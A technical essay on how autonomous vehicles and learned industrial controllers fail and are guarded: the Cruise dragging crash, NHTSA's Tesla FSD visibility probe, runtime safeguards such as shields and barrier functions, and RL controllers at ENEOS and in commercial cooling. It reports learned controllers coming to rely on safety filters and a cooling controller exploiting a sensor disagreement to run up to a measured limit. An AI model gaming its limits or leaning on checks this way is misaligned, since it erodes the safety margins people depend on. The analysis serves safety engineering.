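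The taxi had nobody on board and was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path.

| Seconds before (−) or after the taxi hit her | Event | Taxi's speed |
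|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A fault monitor orders a stop | – |
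| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

Exponent found no evidence that a sensor, actuator or computer had failed. The taxi had tracked the pedestrian for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. A deep-learning model predicted each road user's path and correctly predicted that she would leave the taxi's lane in time. The taxi therefore kept accelerating while she was in front of it, which Koopman thinks may have broken California's rules on approaching pedestrians.

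About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths already showed that they might collide. But the planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own. It did not account for the two colliding and one of them ending up in the taxi's lane.

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had ordered full braking at the moment she landed. The order came half a second later, after the taxi had covered about 14 of the 21.5 feet to the point of impact. Koopman concludes that the taxi could have avoided hitting her. To stop in time by braking only once she landed, it would have had to recognise her without any delay. But the Nissan had hit her in full view of the taxi's cameras two seconds before she landed, and hard braking at any time in those two seconds would also have been enough.

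Exponent nevertheless says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is plausible for a human driver, who by Exponent's figures would have needed at least three seconds to react and brake, but it is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation for the taxi.

### From a wrong position to a wrong manoeuvre

The taxi dragged the woman after its software misidentified where it had hit her. Just before the impact, the taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software located collisions using the object's last tracked position, which was wrong in this case, so it recorded an impact on the side of the taxi instead of the front.

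A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but for a side impact the collision protocol prescribed a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not accept it as a valid place to stop. After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the taxi moved off and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

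The taxi dragged the pedestrian because its software misjudged where the impact was, not because it failed to recognise her as a person. The software had classified her only intermittently since the Nissan hit her, but Cruise's engineers had designed the protocol to treat anything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. The protocol had no similar safeguard against errors about the location of the impact.

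It is unclear how much of the position error came from learned software. Exponent identifies the prediction model as a deep-learning system, but the public version of its report omits most of the detail about tracking. The later steps look like written rules that use the type of object and the location of the impact to assign a severity level and choose how to stop. The rules apparently worked as written but used a wrong estimate, much as the 737 MAX's software used a false angle reading.

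A different rule could have prevented the dragging without better perception. Koopman suggests that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff to assess the situation. Cruise's remote operators connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving again. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to check this.

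When a car may have hit a person, a short delay seems better than driving on. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. But a stationary taxi can block traffic and emergency vehicles. Cruise's cars had already drawn criticism for this, which may have encouraged a rule that got them out of the way quickly. Remote staff can also make mistakes, and Cruise's incident team first labelled this crash a minor collision.

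### A stop for the wrong reason

The taxi stopped the second time because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the other three, not because it had recognised a person. The pedestrian's leg was caught at that wheel, causing the difference. Four seconds after the taxi moved off, the difference had built up enough to trigger a degraded state, a fallback mode for malfunctions. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the taxi's diagnostics had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

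The sensor was working and had correctly registered that the wheels were turning at different speeds. The diagnostic wrongly classified this reading as a sensor fault, but the response to such a fault, stopping the taxi, happened to be the right one. Otherwise, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. It still took another three seconds to come to rest. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's own definitions prescribe a gradual stop for that degraded state.

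Improving the diagnostic alone, so that it could tell a slipping wheel from a faulty sensor, could have made the dragging worse, because the taxi would no longer have had a reason to stop. A better rule would treat any unexplained difference between the wheels just after a collision as a reason to stay still.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Unlike Cruise's driverless taxi, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD senses the road only through cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has worsened and warn the driver.

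The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's software for detecting impaired camera visibility works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened an engineering analysis on 18 March, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each one Full Self-Driving (FSD) had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

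A car hidden by glare can leave an image much like that of an empty road, just as two tanks in different states can give the same gauge reading. If the image contains no trace of the car, even a better obstacle detector can't find it. Fog and glare do leave other signs, such as low contrast or lane markings that fade a short way ahead. A detector can use these to warn that the view is poor, even when it can't tell what is hidden.

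The warning also has to come early. Exponent's review of human driver research gives a typical reaction time of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. At 60 mph, a car travels 176 to 264 feet in that time, and hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 170 feet. The driver therefore needs a warning about 350 to 440 feet before a stationary obstacle, or four to five seconds at that speed. If fog limits visibility to 200 feet, a warning that depends on seeing the obstacle will come too late, so the system has to warn about the fog itself or slow the car down.

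Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six, and it might not have prevented the three. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

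An engineering analysis is a stage of an investigation and does not establish that a defect exists. NHTSA was still collecting evidence on 2 July, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which refers to an "alleged defect". The agency asked how long FSD takes to detect poor visibility once it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long the driver then has before FSD disengages. It also asked which conditions the system cannot detect at all.

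NHTSA wrote in the letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. If so, the drivers were a weak backup, because the information they needed depended on the same cameras that had failed.

In the letter, NHTSA also requests the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar works on a different principle, so it could help in conditions that impair cameras. But the title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented these crashes, and NHTSA does not blame the removal of radar for any of them in the letter.

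### When a backup hides a fault

A car can also behave correctly while its main controller is wrong. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives an example from tests in Las Vegas. Tomov works for Motional, which develops self-driving cars, and describes research that Motional engineers and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in *Nature* in 2026.

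CW-Net is a method for finding out why a driving network made its decisions. It translates the internal activity of an already trained planner into concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and displays them. The final driving decision depends only on these concepts, whereas an ordinary written explanation might sound plausible and still be wrong about what the network used. In benchmark tests, its driving performance was within 1% of leading methods.

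In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety operator in the driver's seat assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display correctly showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, but no such vehicle existed. Such a display therefore shows the sensed status rather than the true state. It was useful in this test because the operator could compare the two by looking out of the window.

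In another test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped safely. But CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the operator became more cautious. Later analysis confirmed that a separate safety system had applied the brakes. Without the display, the operator would have had good reason to think that the planner could handle cyclists. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes helping people anticipate such problems as the purpose of the method.

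A backup can hide how often a planner makes mistakes. Suppose one car's planner ignores one cyclist in ten, and an independent backup fails to act in one of every hundred of those cases. The car then fails to stop for one cyclist in a thousand. A second car has no backup, but its planner ignores only one cyclist in a thousand, so the two cars would rate equally if judged only by successful stops. If dirt then disables the first car's backup sensor, that car will fail to stop a hundred times as often as before.

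The Therac-20's hardware interlocks similarly hid a software fault, which became deadly in a model without them. The answer is to keep the backup and log every time it acts. In 100 encounters with cyclists, the first car's backup would act about ten times, which would reveal the planner's weakness long before an accident did. The log would not show why the planner had ignored the cyclists, but a method like CW-Net could help explain it.

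The Las Vegas tests are weak evidence about the safety of Motional's current cars, because the planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps" and the account describes individual incidents but not how often they occurred. They are better evidence that an experienced operator can see a car stop safely and be wrong about which part of the system stopped it.

### Mechanisms and rates

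A single well-documented crash can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. Once Cruise's engineers knew that misjudging the location of an impact could lead a car to pull over with a person underneath it, one case was enough to justify a correction. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles a month after the crash.

A single crash is much weaker evidence of how often the failure occurs. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event, and he and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown. Vogt may have been right that it was rare, but that was a poor reason to leave the taxis' response to collisions unchanged if engineers could have quickly added a temporary rule against moving after one. The taxis could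 have stayed in service with that rule.

Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one injury per million miles to one per 200 million. The figure also doesn't show whether the taxis were safer than human drivers, because that comparison requires a human injury rate for similar streets and times of day, with the same definition of an injury.

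The Tesla figures do not give a useful crash rate either. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives one crash per 356,000 vehicles, but the 3.2 million includes every car equipped with FSD, however little its owner uses it. A useful rate would divide the crashes in poor visibility by the miles driven with FSD in poor visibility. Investigators would then have to compare that rate with the one for manual driving in the same conditions, because fog makes all driving more dangerous.

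In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by driving mode. These figures would be a considerable improvement, but they would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. They would also start after the fatal crash of November 2023, so a rate that included that crash would need earlier mileage too.

The crash counts may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents, which could increase the count.

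Individual crash reports can leave out the most important event. Cruise's press team told reporters that the taxi had stopped completely right after the impact, and kept saying so after senior staff had learned otherwise. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA did not mention it. Anyone who relied on those reports would have recorded a collision caused by another driver and missed the taxi's own error. The dragging first appeared in the 30-day report, after California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

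## Do runtime safeguards for learned controllers hold when the readings are wrong?

A runtime safeguard checks a learned controller's commands while the system runs and replaces those that could lead to harm. An ordinary interlock acts at a fixed limit, whereas most runtime safeguards predict where a command would take the system. The prediction starts from the estimated state, so an error in the estimate can make a dangerous command look safe. Designers can add a margin for errors up to a known size. The safety proofs don't cover larger errors, and the safeguard can then fail at the same time as the controller.

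### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex arrangement pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use it with a neural network as the unverified controller. Their switching rule depends on the recoverable region R, the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the plant safe. If f(s, a) is the state one step after the network's action a in state s, the rule is:

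use a if f(s, a) lies in R; otherwise switch to the trusted controller

In one example, the trusted controller of a small rover brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration d, the rover stops within v²/(2d), so R contains the states in which this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 2 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s², the rover needs 2 m to stop. If its true speed is 10% above the reading, it needs 2.42 m, so switching to the trusted controller 2.2 m from the obstacle is too late.

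The simpler and popular approach of switching only when the network is about to enter an unsafe state can fail. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that, because of inertia and delays, the trusted controller may take over too late to prevent the violation. For example, if a 4 m tank is filled to 3.9 m and its inlet valve lets in another 0.2 m of liquid while it closes, the tank will overflow even if the valve starts closing immediately. Switching at the edge of the recoverable region avoids this, though it sometimes rules out safe uses of the unverified controller.

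In the traditional arrangement, the trusted controller stays in control after it takes over. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network when a simulation predicts no new switch for a set number of steps, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary.

### Shielding: checking each action

A shield vetoes individual actions. If Ω(s) is the set of actions that are safe in state s, the rule is:

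execute a if a is in Ω(s); otherwise execute some action from Ω(s)

The substitute may be a random safe action or an action chosen by a backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a backup controller, so its method resembles Simplex. The shield allows a learned action if the backup could then bring the system, within N steps, into a region where it can hold the system indefinitely. This must hold with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. The risks add up across steps, so with ε at 0.00001, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%.

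### Control barrier functions: keeping h(x) above zero

A control barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the 4 m tank, h can be the free height, 4 − level. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition for a system that a computer controls in regular steps:

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state), with ρ between 0 and 1

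If ρ is 0.9, the free height may shrink by at most a tenth per step. The filter then allows an inflow of 0.10 m at a level of 3.0 m, 0.04 m at 3.6 m and none at 4.0 m. After k steps, h is still at least ρᵏ times its starting value, so it never falls below zero. When the controller's command exceeds the limit, the filter executes the nearest command that meets the condition. It therefore tends to reduce commands gradually, whereas a simple shield would block them.

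In continuous time, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the limit, where h = 0, the condition does not allow h to fall.

### What the proofs assume

The safety proofs for all these designs depend on an adequate model of the plant, a working fallback and sufficiently accurate knowledge of the state. The model need not be complete in advance, since Goodall's method learns it from data and tracks its uncertainty. Accurate knowledge of the state is harder to get. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the full state, and they acknowledge that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past data is error-prone. Goodall allows for noisy readings, but only if the noise is Gaussian with zero mean and known variance, so a gauge with a constant bias violates the zero-mean assumption.

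A fallback may depend on the same readings as the controller. Goodall's backup is a feedback rule that corrects in proportion to the difference between the estimated state and a stable resting point, so if the estimate is biased, the backup steers to the wrong point. Closing an inlet valve, in contrast, works whatever the gauge shows. A fallback that needs no reading is much more valuable when sensors are suspect, though a drone in flight may not have one.

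### How an error bound becomes a margin

Suppose the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 0.3 m in either direction, and the inlet can raise the level by up to 0.1 m per step. If the gauge shows y, the true level may be as high as y + 0.3, and after one more step of filling it may be as high as y + 0.4. The shield can guarantee that the level stays below 4 m only if it blocks filling whenever the gauge shows 3.6 m or more.

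The margin leaves some of the tank's capacity unused. The tank stops filling at 3.6 to 3.7 m with an accurate gauge, but may stop at 3.3 m with one that reads 0.3 m high. A barrier function can use the same bound by taking the free height as 3.7 − y, which cuts the permitted inflow at an indicated 3.0 m from 0.10 to 0.07 m.

If the tank holds the light liquid from the first section, the gauge shows 70% of the true level, and the error exceeds 0.3 m once the level passes 1 m. At the rim, the gauge shows 2.8 m and the shield still permits filling. The shield acts only when the gauge shows 3.6 m, which would take 5.1 m of liquid, so the tank overflows first. The barrier function doesn't prevent the overflow either, since it still allows 0.09 m per step at the rim. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover this case because one of its assumptions is false.

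An independent float switch at 3.6 m would still stop the filling in time. Engineers could instead widen the margin to cover the 1.2 m error at the rim, but the shield would then block filling at an indicated 2.7 m, even in a tank with an accurate gauge.

### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several ways of setting such a margin. A simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle to reach a goal while staying within limits on tilt and height. Each flight's state estimate had a constant random bias within a bound supplied to the robust filters. The table gives results from 1,000 flights per filter at the higher of two reported error levels.

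| Filter | Unsafe flights | Ran out of time | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function, no margin | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Margin that adapts online | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Command must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for uncontrolled motion only | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
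| Margin set by a neural network | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

Demanding one command that is safe for every possible state causes trouble in front of an obstacle. If the robot may be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre, the best way round differs between the two cases, and no command suits both well. Rober and colleagues therefore take the worst case only for the part of the motion that the command doesn't influence. This leaves a gap in the proof, which they can close for a particular command with a quick extra calculation after choosing it. Their neural network imitates this margin and then shrinks it where simulated flights had room to spare. It costs the drone only about 1% in time compared with the standard filter, but it has no formal guarantee. (Zero unsafe flights in 1,000 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.)

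On a real four-legged robot, the standard filter allowed collisions in 3 of 10 runs, and the filter with the learned margin allowed none. Ten runs each are too few to rule out chance, but the recorded paths show why the collisions happened. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers had added a sideways bias of 15 cm, so the filter misplaced the obstacles.

They had also measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound to cover both errors, which an operator facing an unknown fault can't do. In all these tests, the filter protected a simple rule that headed for the goal. The same filter would be used with a learned controller, which might push against the limit more or less often.

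### Safeguards that read camera images

A learned detector can supply the safeguard's readings, so the safeguard itself then depends on a neural network. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector to locate obstacles in camera images and a shield to check each action against those locations. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, their condition for an acceleration a amounts to

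measured distance − ε > v²/(2B) + (a/B + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

Here v is the speed, B the strongest braking, T the time between decisions and ε the error bound. The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers if it accelerates at a for one interval and then brakes as hard as possible. At 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, this distance is about 11.4 m. If the detector can be wrong by 1 m, the measured free road must be at least 12.4 m before the shield permits the acceleration.

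From the start of training, the shield prevented every unsafe state in four simulated tasks, while a standard learning algorithm took many unsafe actions. In one task, hitting an obstacle scattered new items that earned reward when collected. The shield blocked this exploit, and the controller lost little reward overall.

Hunt and colleagues' proof assumes that the detector's error stays below ε. They acknowledge that no method can verify this, and they know of no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. If the detector misses an obstacle altogether, there is no measured distance to subtract a margin from.

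Another approach is to let the perception network report several possible states. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway. For each image, the network gives a set of possible positions and headings that should contain the true position and heading with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every member of the set. Raising the probability reduced failures but enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck more often because no action was safe for every member.

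The chosen probability holds only if the images the camera records during operation resemble those in the calibration data. The shield changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what its camera records, so Scarbro and colleagues left a full guarantee for later work.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, add memory and a range for each of the network's error rates. Their shield tracks every belief that is consistent with the past readings and those ranges. It permits an action if the action is safe with at least a set probability β under all of these beliefs. Suppose the shield puts the chance that an aircraft is left of the centreline at 40% to 60%. The network then reports "left", which it does in 70% to 90% of cases when the aircraft is on the left and in 20% to 40% when it isn't. The lowest chance consistent with all this is

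0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

An action that is safe only on the left passes if β is 0.5 and fails if β is 0.6.

The table shows 200 simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

| What the shield used | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief from the whole history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
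| All beliefs within the error ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Even the lowest of these failure rates would be unacceptable on a real taxiway. The formal guarantee is also weak, because the probabilities for each step multiply. With β at 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. Raising it to 99% would require a β of about 0.9995, and the shield would then presumably block almost everything.

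The benefit of the extra caution depended on how precisely the readings identified the state. In a pole-balancing task where they nearly identified it, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield. In a grid with 50 states and only three possible readings, tracking all the beliefs cut failures from 16% to 6% but left the vehicle stuck in 80% of runs. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop and call for help. The error ranges reflect the limited calibration data, and a dirty lens could push the real error rates outside them.

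### Checking that reality still matches the model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer add a monitor that checks each observed change against the model used in the safety proof. If a car at speed v accelerates at a rate A for t seconds, it should have gained At in speed and travelled vt + At²/2. As long as the observations match the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof covers.

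As in the earlier probing example, such a monitor could catch the tank's 70% gauge, because the reading rises too little for the metered inflow. It would miss a constant bias. Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner observes the whole state, so they treat a mismatch as a sign of a wrong model, but a wrong reading could equally cause one.

The right response to a mismatch depends on whether the model or the reading is wrong. After a mismatch, the basic algorithm lifts the restrictions and lets the learner try any action. This makes sense if the model is wrong, because a wrong model might forbid the only action that avoids danger. But it would be a bad response to a false level reading, since closing the inlet is safe in either case. A variant rewards the learner for steering back to conditions that the model describes, which reduced the number of unsafe states in preliminary simulations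 of a car's cruise control.

### Training with the safeguard in place

Engineers can add a safeguard after training or run it during training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a controller trained without the safeguard may never learn to act safely, while one trained with it may come to rely on the safeguard.

Adding the filter only after training can also worsen performance. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone whose controller had trained without a filter, and it followed its path poorly once the filter was on. Such a controller may repeatedly issue commands that would cross a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections make the motion jerky. Training with the filter gave smoother and more accurate flight, needed less data, and avoided violating the limits during training.

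Phan and colleagues give the clearest evidence that learned controllers can come to rely on a safeguard. They trained networks on a simple task, balancing a pendulum. Whenever a network proposed an unrecoverable action, the program executed a safe one instead and trained the network on that. They then tested the networks from 1,000 starting positions without the substitution. Every run ended in an unrecoverable proposal, after about 15 steps on average. Other networks, which received a large penalty for each such proposal, made none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The networks trained only on the substitutes had never been penalized for their own dangerous proposals. The result was the same for two learning algorithms.

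*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter still converges to the best safe behaviour if the filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. This is compatible with the pendulum result, because the proof concerns the controller and filter together, whereas Phan and colleagues tested the networks alone.

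Several recent methods therefore keep the filter permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation, so the controller learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through the filter and leaves safety out of the reward. Reliance on the filter does not always grow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trained a controller for a drifting car, the filter made fewer corrections as training went on.

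Relying on the shield may do no harm if the readings are accurate and the shield always runs, but it can do harm when a reading is false. Suppose the reward grows with the amount of liquid in the tank, and the shield stops filling at an indicated 3.6 m. The controller can learn to keep filling until the shield stops it, and the tank never overflows in training. If the gauge later reads 0.5 m low, which is more than the margin allows for, the level would have to reach 4.1 m before the shield acted. With the same error, a controller that stopped by itself at an indicated 3.0 m would leave the level at 3.5 m. Counting the shield's interventions would reveal the reliance before the gauge failed.

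A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of each correction:

reward − α × (proposed command − executed command)²

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this version worked best in their experiments. It discourages reliance on the safeguard but does not keep the controller away from the limit. If the tank's controller stops by itself at an indicated 3.59 m, it incurs no penalty and is almost as exposed to a false reading. Yang and colleagues see an advantage in letting the controller go closer to the limits, because it explores more. That is reasonable when the state estimate is good.

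Yang and colleagues combine a filter with a safety reward during training and then remove the filter. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They give limited computing power and inaccurate state estimates as reasons not to run a filter on such a robot. A filter that acts on a false estimate can do harm, but the trained network also relies on sensor readings, and without the filter nothing checks its commands.

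A more direct remedy is to include false readings in training. Rober and colleagues did this for their learned margin. They gave each simulated run a random bias and penalised violations of the true limit, which a simulator can measure. Engineers could train the controller in the same way, so that working close to the limit reduces its reward whenever the gauge reads low. The controller would then learn to keep a distance suited to the errors in its training. For the tank, training with biases of up to 0.3 m would prepare the controller poorly for a gauge that shows 70% of the true level, and the float switch would still be necessary.

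## How are learned controllers guarded in working plants, and what do official rules ask?

A few learned controllers already run industrial equipment, and their owners have generally kept the conventional safeguards in place. One of the best-known examples controls part of a distillation column in Japan.

### Two valves in a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which its Yokkaichi plant separates from other hydrocarbons by distillation. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators of one purification tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could quickly upset this balance, and conventional controllers had failed to maintain it.

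A reinforcement-learning program from Yokogawa, the plant's control-system supplier, now sets the valves. One of its developers says in Yokogawa's announcement (2022) that the program has to take many sensors and valves into account. The announcement does not list them or specify whether the tower's interlocks have their own level sensor.

The controller learned on a simulator of the tower. Engineers then checked its choices against past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems, and against live data. They sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

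The controller then ran the valves by itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 840 hours nobody took over, and all of the tower's product met its specification. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Written rules limited what the controller could command, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time.

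ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By then it had run through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam use than under manual control. The same trained model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The controller has been in routine use for more than four years, apparently without problems caused by the model.

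These reports come from companies with an interest in the result. Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 account in Control Global, which is based on a talk by an ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's user conference. But ENEOS could have gone back to manual control at any time, so four years of use is good evidence that the controller works well in ordinary operation.

It is much weaker evidence of how the controller would handle a false reading. Suppose a level sensor of this kind develops a serious hidden error once every ten years on average. The chance of no such error in four years is then about 67%, so even a controller that handled false readings badly could easily have a clean record. If an error did occur, the written limits or an interlock may have dealt with it, and the published accounts don't report how often either acted.

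Engineers could get more direct evidence from the simulator by biasing or freezing its level reading and seeing where the controller takes the tower. Checking the controller against data from past problems is also useful, but recorded data doesn't change with its commands, so this shows only what the controller would have done next, not the result.

### Cooling systems with published sensor checks

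DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane have published far more about the sensor faults they encountered. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In both, a learned controller ran the plant that chills water for air conditioning, alternating daily with the usual rule-based controller. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

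The data contained stuck sensors, sudden jumps, missing values and physically impossible readings. Some sensors used different units from the limits engineers had written for them. The team recalculated some bad values from other readings and dropped the rest from the training data. While the controller ran, automatic checks caught many such faults, and the system could fill a short gap with a recent reading. People found other faults only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the building had switched it off.

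Detecting slow drift required comparing sensors. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be at nearly the same temperature as the water in the common pipe it feeds. Luo and colleagues plotted the two sensors' readings against each other at such times and found that the readings disagreed. In one case the disagreement changed abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensors.

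**The controller learned to exploit one such disagreement.** A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common pipe, where the water was not supposed to exceed 45°F. With the chiller set to 45°F, the pipe sensor read 43°F. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F, which raised the pipe reading to the 45°F limit.

Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which it is if the chiller's sensor reads high. But if the pipe's sensor reads 2°F low, the water is really at 47°F, and the controller has relied on a margin that didn't exist. The readings are the same in both cases, so it would take a third thermometer to show which sensor is wrong. The stakes are low in an air-conditioned building, but a controller that saves energy by running up to a measured limit would also do so where the stakes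 are higher.

The controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of commands every five minutes. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. For an upper limit, a combination passed only if

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is their standard deviation. If the networks predict a water temperature of 44.5°F on average, with a spread of 0.7°F, the combination fails a 45°F limit. This makes the controller more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, where the networks tend to disagree. It gives no protection against a biased sensor, because all ten networks learned from the same readings and will agree on the same wrong value.

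Early networks predicted well but largely ignored the commands, because most of the older data came from the rule-based controller, which seldom varied them. The engineers therefore wrote a few dozen tests, based on known physical relations, to check whether a network had learned what the commands did. For instance, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. The average score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new network, even when its overall prediction error was larger.

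Another 59 limits applied directly to the commands, which the controller could always obey. The building's own control system then checked each command again and could change it. If the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no combination of commands passed every check, control went back to the ordinary rules. Some of these handovers were caused by engineers writing limits that contradicted each other, rather than by any danger.

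Handing control back to written rules protects a building against a bad learned policy, but less well against a false reading, because the rules presumably rely on many of the same sensors.

Google had used a similar arrangement in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Both the cloud software and the local control system checked the remaining actions against limits. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which reduced the possible energy savings, but still reported savings of around 30%.

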